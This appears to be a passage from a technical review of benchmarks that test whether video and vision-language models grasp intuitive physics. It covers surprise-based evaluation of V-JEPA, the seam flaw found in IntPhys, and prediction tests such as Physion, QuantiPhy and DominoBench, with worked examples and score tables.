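Much of what changes in a video is unpredictable and unrelated to the physics being tested, such as the exact flutter of a leaf. Prediction error measured in pixels includes all of these changes. V-JEPA's encoder and predictor are trained together, which encourages the encoder to keep what is predictable and drop the rest.

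Nvidia's video generator Cosmos predicts compressed codes and then decodes them into pixels, so its surprise can be measured on either. Bordes and colleagues tested both on the original IntPhys and found that Cosmos scored at chance with pixels and about 85% with the codes.

### From window errors to a verdict

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and four windows cover the video. These are invented errors:

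| Video | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible: the ball comes out | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.2075 | 0.22 |
| Impossible: the ball never comes out | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

The impossible video has the higher surprise on both measures, so the model gets the pair right. But suppose a possible video from a busier scene, with leaves blowing about, has an average surprise of 0.35. If researchers judge videos one at a time against a fixed threshold, any threshold low enough to flag the missing-ball video, whose average is 0.23, also flags the leafy one. Using the maximum doesn't help here, because a maximum can't be lower than the average. The leafy video's maximum is therefore at least 0.35, which is above the missing-ball video's maximum of 0.30.

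Matched pairs avoid this problem, so predictive models do much better on them. The table shows error rates for the largest V-JEPA on the private test set of IntPhys. For single videos, the error is the chance that a random possible video gets a higher surprise score than a random impossible one.

| Principle | Pairs, average surprise | Pairs, maximum surprise | People, pairs | Single videos, average surprise | Single videos, maximum surprise | People, single videos |
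|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 0.3% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 38.3% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Shape constancy | 0.0% | 4.4% | 14.5% | 39.2% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| Continuity | 0.1% | 12.9% | 30.0% | 37.1% | 29.7% | 38.0% |

Average surprise works better for pairs because it picks up small differences between two otherwise identical videos. For single videos, maximum surprise works better because it isolates the most surprising moment, so the general difficulty of the scene matters less.

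### What V-JEPA scored in 2025

Garrido and colleagues measured the V-JEPA pair scores mentioned earlier, 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, as well as a score of 62% on InfLevel. They also tested the pixel predictor VideoMAEv2 and two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the same benchmarks, and all three scored only slightly above untrained networks.

The vision-language models produce only text, so the researchers tested them differently, showing them both videos and asking which one broke the laws of physics. Gemini declined to choose in 10% to 15% of cases, which counted as errors. A model that declined that often and guessed on the rest would score about 43% to 45%, so declining to answer may explain part of Gemini's poor performance. Qwen2-VL always chose, but it often gave the two videos nearly equal probabilities.

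V-JEPA's ability was patchy. Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller version five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks on GRASP.

| GRASP principle | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |

The model showed no clear gain on colour constancy, solidity or collision. Its near-perfect support score is less impressive than it looks, because a model can pass that test using a single late frame. Garrido and colleagues suspect that collisions are too quick for the model's frame rate and too rare in its training videos.

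On InfLevel, V-JEPA did well only on tests with hidden objects (72.1%, against 52.5% for untrained networks). It had little chance of doing well on solidity and gravity, because those tests depend on an earlier clip that shows whether a container has a bottom, and the model's memory doesn't reach back that far.

The best context length was also chosen separately for each principle. This raises the untrained networks' scores too, so they are a better baseline than 50%. V-JEPA's accuracy was only slightly lower with a fixed two-frame context for every principle.

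Garrido and colleagues concluded that a model can acquire intuitive physics from ordinary video, without the built-in concepts of objects that some psychologists attribute to infants. They found that a model trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos exceeded 70% accuracy on every IntPhys principle.

### A flaw in the original IntPhys

That conclusion relied heavily on IntPhys, but *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust et al., 2026) found a defect in the benchmark's impossible videos. To make one object turn into two behind a screen, IntPhys joins the beginning of one rendered video to the end of another. The noise in the two renders differs by one or two grey levels out of 255, so it changes at the join. When a screen hides the event, the noise changes seconds before the screen falls and reveals the impossible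 result.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a simple detector to check whether the seam was enough to solve the test. It finds the first frame at which the two videos of a pair differ, then picks the video whose still background changes more at that frame. The detector does not model objects or motion, and it got 99.8% of 6,480 pairs right.

In hindsight, V-JEPA's results were a sign that it might be detecting changes in noise rather than violations of physics. When a continuity violation happened behind a screen, people got 40% of the pairs wrong, while V-JEPA got 0.2% wrong using average surprise. A noise change would be as easy to detect in the videos that people found hardest as in the others.

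The researchers then repaired the videos by replacing each pixel in the impossible video with its counterpart in the possible one wherever the two were within three grey levels of each other. Only the physical event now differs between the two videos. They call this version IntPhys v1.1.

| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-L | 70.3% | 58.4% |
| V-JEPA 2-H | 87.3% | 69.4% |
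| V-JEPA 2-g | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1-G | 92.4% | 64.6% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% |

The letters mark the size of the encoder, from L to G. AVJ-WM is the researchers' own model, which predicts both video and audio. All these scores are well above chance, since random guessing would score within about a point of 50% on this many pairs. V-JEPA 2-H reached 83.4% on continuity and 72.2% on permanence but only 52.6% on shape constancy. The models therefore have some ability, but their scores are well below 98%.

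The table has no v1.1 score for the original V-JEPA, so it is unknown how much of its 98% would hold on that version. It is also unknown whether the finding about 128 hours of video would hold. The GRASP and InfLevel results don't depend on the seam. V-JEPA 2.1 has since reached 80.6% on InfLevel's hidden-object test, but it still scores at chance on solidity and gravity.

### Why scores fell on IntPhys 2

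The loss of the seam may partly explain why the predictive models fall to near 50% on IntPhys 2, but limited memory is also a plausible cause. V-JEPA's best window on this benchmark covers less than three seconds. If a screen hides a ball for longer than that, the context contains no sign of the ball, so its absence is no harder to predict than its return.

At a lower frame rate, the window covers more time, but objects move further between frames. Sixteen frames at two per second cover eight seconds, with half a second between frames. Using more frames helps with memory, but if the context fills most of a long window, the first forecast comes late in the video, possibly after the impossible event. Bordes and colleagues therefore start with a short context and let it grow, so that the model forecasts every frame except the first.

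Bordes and colleagues also tried giving V-JEPA a longer memory, with a context of up to 20 frames spaced ten apart, which reaches back almost 200 frames. In a simple test scene, surprise fell while only the occluder was moving and rose when the ball rolled in and sped up. But when the ball should have reappeared, surprise was no higher for the impossible videos than for the possible ones. The researchers think that looking back so far was too difficult for the model.

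Newer results suggest that a longer window is not enough. AVJ-WM can take in up to 64 seconds of video, much longer than an IntPhys 2 clip, but it scored 49.0% on the benchmark's main set. V-JEPA 2.1 scored 47.2%. Both scores are within the range of about 46% to 54% expected from guessing on the 506 pairs.

The leading vision-language models have pulled ahead. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite the Center for AI Safety's AI Dashboard, which lists IntPhys 2 scores of 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini-4 Argon. Both are about 20 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2025 score and come from the harder task of judging single videos.

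These scores are close enough to 75% that the models may be using the shortcut described earlier, which gets three of a scene's four videos right without any physics. Publishing the share of scenes with all four verdicts correct would show whether they are.

### Whether surprise tracks physics

Researchers still use surprise as evidence of physical understanding. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduces a small model that predicts what happens in simulated worlds and whose surprise rose when objects teleported to random places. But such odd motion may be hard to forecast in itself.

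In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) separated the event from its physics by rendering a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening.

| | The ball stops at platform height | The ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

V-JEPA 2 was given the first 12 of 48 frames and forecast the other 36. Across 256 versions of the scene, its average error was higher for stopping than for falling, whether or not there was a platform. A sudden stop may be harder to forecast than continued motion. A model whose error is always higher for stopping is right about the opening and wrong about the platform, so it scores exactly 50% on pairs. If the researchers had tested only the opening, V-JEPA 2 would have seemed to understand that balls need support.

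They also tried the fixed threshold from the toy example, setting it on 24 other versions of the scene and applying it to the 256. Balanced accuracy was 53.9%, and the threshold flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the platform.

Other changes unrelated to physics also affected the error. In videos of colliding objects, repeating a single frame for a whole window usually gave a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 a higher error than the real footage did, while shifting the colours throughout the window lowered the error. Unlike in the usual set-up, the model in this experiment saw the whole window before predicting part of it.

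A model's internal features can contain physical information that its surprise doesn't reflect. A probe trained on V-JEPA 2's features distinguished possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for a probe trained on VideoMAE2's features. But the set included recoloured copies, and on the original videos alone the V-JEPA 2 probe's accuracy was 54.8%, which was not clearly better than that of a classifier using simple colour and motion statistics.

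The flipped-video test in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, which Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod of MIT presented at the 2026 meeting of the Vision Sciences Society, also counts against the original V-JEPA. The model's surprise followed the physics on GRASP but not on IntPhys, where it rose for mirror images but not for upside-down or reversed videos. The mirror result is more damaging, because some reversed videos shouldn't raise surprise. A ball rolling steadily across a floor, for example, looks just as plausible backwards.

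### Measuring only where the violation shows

Another weakness of averaging over a whole video is that the violation may occupy only a small patch of the picture for under a second. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation becomes visible by finding the pixels at which the objects in the possible and impossible videos differ. They then compared two scores, one based on the model's error in those patches and the other on its error over the whole picture. Under both, the model is right if its error is higher for the impossible video.

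They ran a V-JEPA model, partway through training on video from children's head cameras, on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts.

| | Right in the marked patches | Wrong in the marked patches |
|---|---|---|
| Right over the whole picture | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole picture | 24 | 60 |

The two verdicts disagreed on 28.7% of the pairs. Of the 66 pairs that the model got right on the usual measure, 19 were right only because of errors elsewhere in the picture. In one of these, the marked patches gave a strongly wrong answer (−0.0318), but the background raised the total just above zero (0.0007). In another pair, the marked patches gave a clear correct signal (0.0691), but the rest of the picture outweighed it (−0.0169).

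This model scored poorly on both measures, at 44% and 47%, so the disagreement rate may not apply to stronger models. The two measures differed more for some of the other models. On continuity, a V-JEPA trained on a different set of head-camera videos fell from about 80% over the whole picture to 54% in the marked patches, while the large V-JEPA trained on internet video rose from 68% to 73%.

Xu and Cai also found an IntPhys example in which three of the four models had a higher error for the possible video at the spot where the violation occurred. They suggest the reason is that the possible video contained motion there and the impossible one did not. If a ball vanishes, only the background remains, which is easy to predict. Surprise can then be lower for the impossible event even if the model tracks the ball reasonably well.

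### Training on what children see

Babies learn about objects from far less visual input than these models receive, so the models may be trained on the wrong kind of video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, a 2025 opinion paper from New York University, tested this possibility with a V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam and evaluated on the main set of IntPhys 2. SAYCam contains 472 hours of head-camera recordings from three children aged 6 to 32 months.

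| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |

The models' surprise curves for matched possible and impossible videos were nearly identical, so small fluctuations could decide which video had the higher average surprise. The researchers conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and that models may need information about movement and action, since children learn partly by moving and handling things.

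The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because all four scores are compatible with guessing, given a standard error of about 2.2 points on 506 pairs. A test that every model fails can't show which training data are better. The models may also have failed because of their short memory, which no choice of video would fix. The researchers acknowledge that 472 hours is a small fraction of what a child sees in two years. Their idea about action is reasonable, but they did not test it by training a model on action data.

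### Sight and sound on the same test

Studies usually compare predictive and vision-language models on different tasks, for example by measuring surprise in the former and asking the latter yes-or-no questions. IntPhys-X, which Villar-Corrales and colleagues released in November 2026, tests both kinds on the same items. Each item has a query in one medium and two options in the other, such as a silent video of a drumstick striking twice and two soundtracks, one with two beats and one with three. Answering requires both the video and the sound, and guessing scores 50%.

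The models still choose their answers in different ways. Vision-language models read a prompt and choose a letter. JEP-AV, the encoder underlying AVJ-WM, turns the query and the options into vectors and picks the option most similar to the query. AVJ-WM uses surprise, with a correction for the problem in the toy example. Its score is its error in forecasting the sound with the video, minus its error with the video hidden. If a complicated soundtrack has an error of 0.35 with the video and 0.40 without it, and a simple one has 0.20 both times, the simple soundtrack has the lower raw error. The complicated one has the lower corrected score, because the video helped to forecast it.

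The table shows a selection of the results. "Rendered" clips come from a simulator and "filmed" clips are real recordings.

| What the model has to match | People | JEP-AV-L (similarity) | AVJ-WM (surprise) | Gemini-4 Argon (prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of impacts, rendered | 98.7% | 74.2% | 48.0% | 55.8% |
| Timing of impacts, rendered | 95.0% | 83.7% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| Material struck, rendered | 96.6% | 45.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
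| Number of impacts, filmed | 99.3% | 76.9% | 80.7% | 78.2% |
| Timing of impacts, filmed | 94.5% | 78.4% | 88.2% | 76.2% |
| Material struck, filmed | 93.5% | 66.6% | 57.5% | 79.0% |

Across all nine tests of this kind, JEP-AV-L averaged 65.5% and Gemini-4 Argon 65.3%, against 94.8% for people. JEP-AV-L did better on the number and timing of impacts in rendered clips, and Gemini did better on materials. Gemini's material score fell by 20 points on the rendered pairs, which differ only in the material. Villar-Corrales and colleagues think that vision-language models recall how familiar objects usually sound instead of working it out from the clip.

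AVJ-WM, which was trained only on natural video, had the best scores of any model on the number and timing of filmed impacts, but it was at or below chance on the rendered versions. If surprise is this sensitive to how a clip looks, low scores on the rendered scenes of IntPhys 2 may also partly reflect the rendering.

Low frame rates may also limit some models. People's accuracy in judging the timing of rendered impacts dropped from 95.0% to 72.1% when they watched at two frames per second, and several of the models receive only a few frames per second.

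Three harder tests first show a clip that teaches what unfamiliar sounds mean, then play only the sounds. In one, a ball is under one of three cups, and each sound stands for lifting a particular cup or swapping a particular pair. The model has to work out where the ball ends up. The order of the swaps matters, so counting the sounds isn't enough. People got 84.4% right. Gemini-4 Argon got 50.8% and AVJ-WM 51.2%, both at chance.

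## Predicting collisions and later motion

In IntPhys 2 and most of GRASP, the model is shown a finished event and has to judge whether it could have happened. In a prediction test, the model gets a video that stops early, or only a still image, and has to predict what comes next, such as whether two balls will collide, where they will be in three seconds, or who will get hit. The correct answer comes from the rest of the simulation, which the model is never shown.

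Predicting motion usually takes more precision than judging whether a video is plausible. A viewer can reject a video of a ball passing through a brick with only the rough expectation that balls don't do that. Predicting where the ball will be two seconds after it bounces off the brick also requires its speed and direction.

### How a small error grows

A ball on a frictionless track one metre long starts 0.2 metres from the left end, moves right at 0.5 metres per second and rebounds from the ends without losing speed. In 5 seconds it travels 2.5 metres. It covers 0.8 metres to the right end, one metre back to the left end and a final 0.7 metres to the right, which puts it 0.7 metres from the left end.

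Now suppose a model reads the speed as 0.52 metres per second, which is 4% too high. It calculates that the ball travels 2.6 metres in 5 seconds and puts it at 0.8 metres, which is off by 10 centimetres. The error grows by 2 centimetres every second, so after 10 seconds it has doubled to 20 centimetres. The model then puts the ball at 0.6 metres when it is at 0.8.

The same small error can also change which events the model predicts. After 9.4 seconds the real ball is still 10 centimetres short of its fifth rebound, while the model's ball has already made it. The balls are only about a centimetre apart at that moment, but they are moving in opposite directions, and the model's rebound count would be one too high.

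Collisions between balls make errors grow much faster. When a rolling ball strikes a resting one of the same size, the struck ball leaves along the line joining their centres. If the balls are 6 centimetres across and the model misplaces the rolling ball's path by 1 centimetre in a nearly head-on collision, that line turns by almost ten degrees. After rolling half a metre, the struck ball is about 8 centimetres from its predicted position. That is more than the width of a ball, so it may miss a third ball that the model predicted it would hit.

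People can't avoid these errors either, so a low score on a prediction test is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. Several of the newest tests don't include one.

### Questions about objects that may collide

Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVRER*, built 20,000 five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders that slide across a tabletop and bump into each other. All the objects are the same size, so nothing bounces upwards. Each simulation runs for seven seconds and the video leaves out the last two, which supply the answers to questions about the future. A program wrote more than 300,000 questions of four types:

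- Descriptive: what is in the video, such as how many metal objects are moving when it ends.
- Explanatory: which object or event is responsible for a collision.
- Predictive: which event will happen next.
- Counterfactual: what would happen without one of the objects.

Descriptive questions have one-word answers. The other questions have two to four options, and the model must mark each option as right or wrong. Random guessing marks half of the options correctly, but it gets only a quarter of the predictive questions entirely right, because each has two options. The table gives the percentage of questions that some of the 2019 systems got entirely right.

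| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.2 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
| TVQA+ | 72.0 | 23.7 | 48.9 | 4.1 |
| MAC (V+) | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |

MAC (V+), a question-answering network that also receives an outline of every object, described the videos well but did poorly on all questions that required reasoning about causes or predicting events. NS-DR, which Yi and colleagues built, lists the objects and predicts their motion with a learned physics model. It did worst on counterfactual questions, which require predicting the longest stretch of motion. TVQA+ scored below random guessing on those questions, although it got 53.9% of the individual options right. A system that tends to give every option the same verdict would produce that pattern.

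The survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* credits CLEVRER with founding a subfield. But CLEVRER's questions are elaborate, so a model can fail one by losing track of the wording. *Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reduced the task to one yes-or-no question, whether the red object will touch the yellow one.

Physion has eight kinds of scene, including rows of dominoes, stacks that may topple, objects that roll or slide, and draping cloth. Contact is a sign of some larger event. For example, the red block may touch the yellow mat only if the whole row of dominoes falls. Each kind of scene has 150 test videos, half of which end in contact.

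Bear and colleagues recruited 800 people and excluded 112 who failed attention checks. Participants saw the first frame for two seconds, with the two objects flashing red and yellow, and then 1.5 seconds of motion before answering. They were right 71% of the time. On some scenes most of them answered wrong, often because an object teetered on the brink of falling and then went the less likely way.

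The vision models of 2021 predicted far less accurately than people. Models that received every object's exact position and shape from the simulator did much better, and one of them matched people overall. Bear and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was extracting physical information from the video. They also found that the vision models predicted no better using their own forecasts of later frames than using the opening frames alone, so any success they had came from cues already visible at the start.

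The gap in average accuracy between models and people has since nearly closed. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the features of V-JEPA 2 that reached 73.2% on Physion, against 74.2% for people in the same analysis. The probe was trained on about 8,000 labelled videos, whereas the people had practised on ten.

V-JEPA 2 and people had similar average accuracy, but the model disagreed with the human majority on 26.4% of the videos. The majorities of two random halves of the human group disagreed on only 4.8%. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to people's, it would disagree with the human majority on about 39% of the videos, so some of the same scenes are hard for both. V-JEPA 2 did better than people on linked objects (75.6% against 63.8%) and worse on dominoes (58.2% against 68.7%) and on rolling and sliding (75.9% against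 87.7%). Two other encoders that Li and colleagues tested also did worse than people on dominoes and rolling. In a domino scene, most of the chain reaction has not yet happened when the video stops.

In Physion, most of the information needed to predict the outcome is in the objects' appearance and arrangement. *Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) makes the outcome depend on mass, friction, elasticity or deformability, which a viewer cannot see in a still picture. For example, a falling domino knocks over a light neighbour but may not knock over a heavy one that looks the same. Each video begins with the objects interacting, so that a viewer can work out the hidden property. In many scenes, a curtain then slides across, the objects return to new positions behind it, and the question follows.

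The Physion++ videos come in pairs that have the same first frame after the opening inference part but different outcomes, with 96 pairs for each property. A model that ignores the opening therefore cannot tell the two apart. Tung and colleagues removed the opening to see whether it helped, and found that no model reliably used it. All the models did much worse than people, and their predictions correlated poorly with human ones. In the 2026 *PhysMind* tests, GPT-5.5 still did no better than random guessing at getting both videos of a Physion++ pair right.

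### Measuring a speed

Predicting the motion of the ball on the track depends heavily on reading its speed correctly. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can give a speed, size or acceleration as a number. It has 3,355 questions about 569 videos from simulations, laboratories and the internet. In each question, the model is given one real-world quantity and must work out another. For example, given that some billiard balls are 57.4 millimetres in diameter, it must say how fast the orange ball is moving after one second.

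A solver converts pixels into real units. If a ball 57.4 millimetres wide spans 40 pixels, each pixel stands for 57.4 / 40 = 1.435 millimetres. If the ball covers 300 pixels in a second, its speed is about 43 centimetres per second.

QuantiPhy gives partial credit for close answers. The score is the share of ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, that the answer's relative error falls within. An estimate that is 20% off falls within six of them and scores 0.6. Reading 0.5 metres per second as 0.52 is 4% off and would earn full marks, but it misplaced the ball on the track by 20 centimetres after ten seconds, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good long-range forecast.

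On a scale from 0 to 100, people averaged 55.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1 from November 2025 averaged 53.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 49.6. The best open model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, averaged 46.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22.8. The human average is a weak benchmark for intuition, since most people can catch a ball without being able to state its speed in centimetres per second.

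The models came close to people partly by guessing typical values. In a separate comparison, ChatGPT-5.1 scored 56.1 with the video and 39.0 without it, while the older ChatGPT-5 did better without the video (50.8) than with it (34.2). The researchers also changed the supplied quantity to an unrealistic value. If a model were measuring from the video, being told that a ball was ten times as wide would make its speed estimate ten times as high. ChatGPT-5.1 fell to 15.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 60.9 to 29.9, because their answers stayed near realistic values. For falling objects, GPT-5.1 often gave roughly the textbook acceleration due to gravity, even if the object in the video accelerated differently.

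On QuantiPhy, models scored higher when a video contained several objects, and cluttered backgrounds had little effect. The extra objects probably serve as references for measurement. In tasks that require forecasting, extra objects also add possible collisions.

### Where things will be after a set time

For *DynaPix*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 collision scenes in the style of CLEVRER. They cut each video short and asked the model to choose the correct later frame from four options, so no numerical answer was needed. Most of the wrong frames come from other moments in the same scene, so they show the same objects and background as the correct one. For the ball on the track, the options would show it at different points along the metre.

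Some questions ask for the scene just after the next collision. Others ask for the scene exactly one or two seconds later, or after a short interval. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for each kind of question.

| | After a collision | One or two seconds later | After a short interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| People | 58.3 | 83.3 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.7 | 27.3 | 42.0 |
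| Qwen3.6-27B | 26.1 | 20.3 | 27.1 |
| VLM2Vec | 71.1 | 24.1 | 55.6 |

No model beat guessing by more than a few points on questions where only elapsed time identified the right frame. People found those questions the easiest and answered them in a median of about 16 seconds, compared with 40 seconds for the collision questions.

The human study was small. Three annotators judged 59 items between them, and the 83.3% score probably means 10 right out of 12 or 20 out of 24. That is still far above chance, so the questions can be answered, but the sample is too small to measure how much better people are than the models.

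The good scores on collision questions may not come from forecasting. VLM2Vec turns the clip, the question and each frame into vectors and picks the closest frame, without producing a forecast. A frame of two objects that have just collided may simply be a closer match for a question about what follows. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the question types differ in other ways besides how they specify the moment, and that they did not test whether a model could pick the right frame without the clip. Qwen3.6-27B scored low partly because 19% of its replies contained no usable choice.

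The models scored so close to chance on the timed questions that the one-second and two-second questions looked equally hard. A difference appeared only after the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on written explanations drawn from the simulator's records. Its accuracy rose from 28.8% to 64.0% at one second, but only from 26.6% to 37.6% at two.

A harder version replaces the four options with 10,000 frames. The best untrained system ranked the correct frame first 13.3% of the time, and the correct frame's median rank was sixth. So the system usually found roughly the right moment in the right scene, but usually not the exact frame.

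DynaPix covers only open models. For commercial models, the closest test of elapsed time is *BilliardPhys-Bench*, which Wang, Li and colleagues published in May 2026. Each item is one still image of a billiards table with seven balls. An arrow shows the white ball's direction, and a number in the corner gives its speed. The prompt supplies the friction formula and states that balls lose no energy in collisions. The model must predict which balls and walls the white ball will hit, and where every ball will be after one to five seconds. A predicted position counts as correct if it is within one ball's radius of the true one.

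The friction is so low that a ball moving at 0.5 metres per second would lose about 0.02 metres per second each second and roll for more than six metres before stopping. On a table two metres long, it could rebound several times.

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, a weighted average of 73.58%, followed by GPT-5.4-Pro with 72.29%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.84%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Pro placed the balls correctly about 87% of the time at one second and more than 60% of the time at five seconds. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 77.93% to 62.27% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and from 57.00% to 44.71% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus.

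Accuracy in predicting which walls the ball would hit didn't decline in the same way. Qwen3.6-Plus stayed between about 85% and 91% at every time span, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at five seconds, 89.54%. This task is easier than predicting the ball's exact position, since a small error in speed usually changes the position without adding or removing a rebound.

Models differed widely on ball collisions. GPT-5.4-Pro averaged 78.02% and GPT-5.5 74.43%, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 20.01% and GPT-5.4 15.66%. GPT-5.4-Pro has the same base model as GPT-5.4 but reasons longer before answering. It and GPT-5.5 used about eight times as many tokens as the other models.

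Wang and colleagues describe a "stasis bias", in which models predict no collision when the outcome is hard to work out. The low scores don't quite fit that account, because collisions occur in only about half of the scenes, so a model that always predicted none should be right about half the time. A score of 16% makes sense only if the scoring mostly weights scenes with collisions, or if the model also predicts many collisions that don't happen.

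The position scores may overstate some models' ability to predict motion. In the scenes without a collision, six of the seven balls never move, and a model can place them by reading their coordinates off the axes. This would help explain why GPT-5.4 placed balls correctly 80.86% of the time at one second but identified so few of the collisions. The benchmark has no human scores, and because every table has seven balls, it can't show how accuracy changes as objects are added.

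### Chain reactions close to a tipping point

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026), which came out in November, tests the most recent commercial models. Each of its 854 items is a still drawing of a chain reaction on a visible grid. One person pushes a ball, which sets off three to five mechanisms, such as ledges, pits, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes. The model must say which people in the picture die. The prompt gives the rules, including the strength of gravity, the densities of stone and wood, and the speed of the first push.

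The items come in pairs that differ in one measurement, such as the width of a seesaw's counterweight. The difference is one to three grid steps, each usually a quarter of a square, and it reverses the outcome for exactly one person.

Small differences in height or speed can determine whether a falling ball hits a person. In a simplified example, a ball leaves a ledge horizontally at 3 squares per second, and a person lies on the ground below, reaching to 2 squares from the foot of the ledge. A ball that falls a height *h* lands 3 × √(2*h*/9.81) squares out. From a height of 2 squares it lands 1.92 squares out and hits the person. From 2.25 squares it lands 2.03 squares out and misses. A model that overestimates the ball's speed by 5% would wrongly predict a miss in the first case, with the ball landing 2.01 squares out.

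Ferrara tested 30 models on each item twice, once without help and once with a written hint that gives the inputs and calculation needed to find the answer. As in other paired tests, a model that gives both items in a pair the same answer scores 50%. The table shows results for 124 items that all of these models answered.

| Model | Deciding person, no help | Deciding person, with the calculation | Both items fully right, no help | Both items fully right, with the calculation |
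|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 72% | 82% | 34% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 92% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 70% | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 85% | 24% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 91% | 13% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 57% | 90% | 16% | 52% |

With 124 items, differences of a few points mean little. The top four are clearly better than guessing without help. GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra kept their lead on the full set, and each got the deciding person right 75% of the time.

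On the full set, four Claude models gave identical answers to both items in 50% to 69% of the pairs. Their confident predictions, which put the deciding person's chance of death at 80% or more or at 20% or less, were right only 59% to 63% of the time.

Hints that only pointed to the deciding step helped much less than the calculation did. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% unaided, 65% with a pointer and 91% with the calculation. When three Claude models received exact coordinates instead of the picture, their unaided scores rose only from 57–59% to 60–64%, so misreading the drawing accounts for few of their errors.

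The calculation includes quantities that a still image can't show, such as the ball's speed when it arrives at a ledge. Without the hint, a model has to work these out from the rules and the earlier part of the chain, and an error at an early mechanism carries through to the later ones. The hint removes this accumulated error by supplying the numbers, so the jump to 91% doesn't prove that the model could have found them itself.

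Some calculations remained hard even when written out. The Claude models improved only from 51–57% to 61–68% on pendulums, where the ball has to hit the pendulum before the swing matters, and they didn't improve on jumps.

DominoBench's items resemble exam problems presented as pictures. Most people would see at once that a boulder tips a seesaw with a pebble on the other end, but not whether a counterweight of 1.25 or 1.5 squares is enough to hold it. Ferrara did not test people, who might do little better than the models without pencil and paper. The benchmark is good evidence about whether models can find and compute a deciding quantity unprompted, but weaker evidence about intuitive physics of the kind infants have.

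### From following a scene to changing it

A benchmark with only one kind of question can't show where a model's understanding of a scene fails. In *Watch, Don't Glance*, Hanif, Khan and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 short clips with ten questions each, arranged in five ascending levels. For a clip of turning gears, the first level involves counting the gears, the second identifying which way one of them turns, and the third finding the slowest. The fourth level requires several steps of reasoning, and the fifth involves predicting what would change if the first gear ran in reverse.

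The clips fall into 40 groups, including bouncing balls, balance scales, leaking jugs, shell games, rope braids and chess moves. A program computes every answer from the simulated scene, and reruns the whole simulation for the counterfactual questions. Some groups test rule-following rather than physics, so the average score reflects a good deal of both.

The researchers tested eleven open models on 100,000 of the questions. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, got 55.6% right. Always choosing the most common answer letter for each group and level gets 28.1%, so the researchers also report each model's gain over that baseline as a share of the largest possible gain. For Qwen3.6-27B, this is (55.6 − 28.1) / (100 − 28.1), or about 38%.

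Three annotators answered 7,720 of the questions and got 91.2% right, while the best model got 61.1% on the same ones. The human sample is far larger than DynaPix's, and the annotators' accuracy shows that the questions are clear.

Accuracy fell by up to 37 points from the lowest level to the highest. On counterfactual questions, the three best models closed only 13% to 16% of the gap above the baseline, and the other eight closed 6% or less. Like the CLEVRER counterfactuals on which NS-DR did worst in 2019, these questions require a forecast of a scene that the video never shows.

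The models used the video. When given only the final frame, Qwen3.8-27B and two Gemma models lost 14 to 15 points on the adjusted scale, and Molmo2-8B lost about 6. Shuffling the frames lowered the scores of two of the three models tested this way by about 10 points each. This is better evidence that models attend to motion than many of the video benchmarks in the *Video-Index* audit provide.

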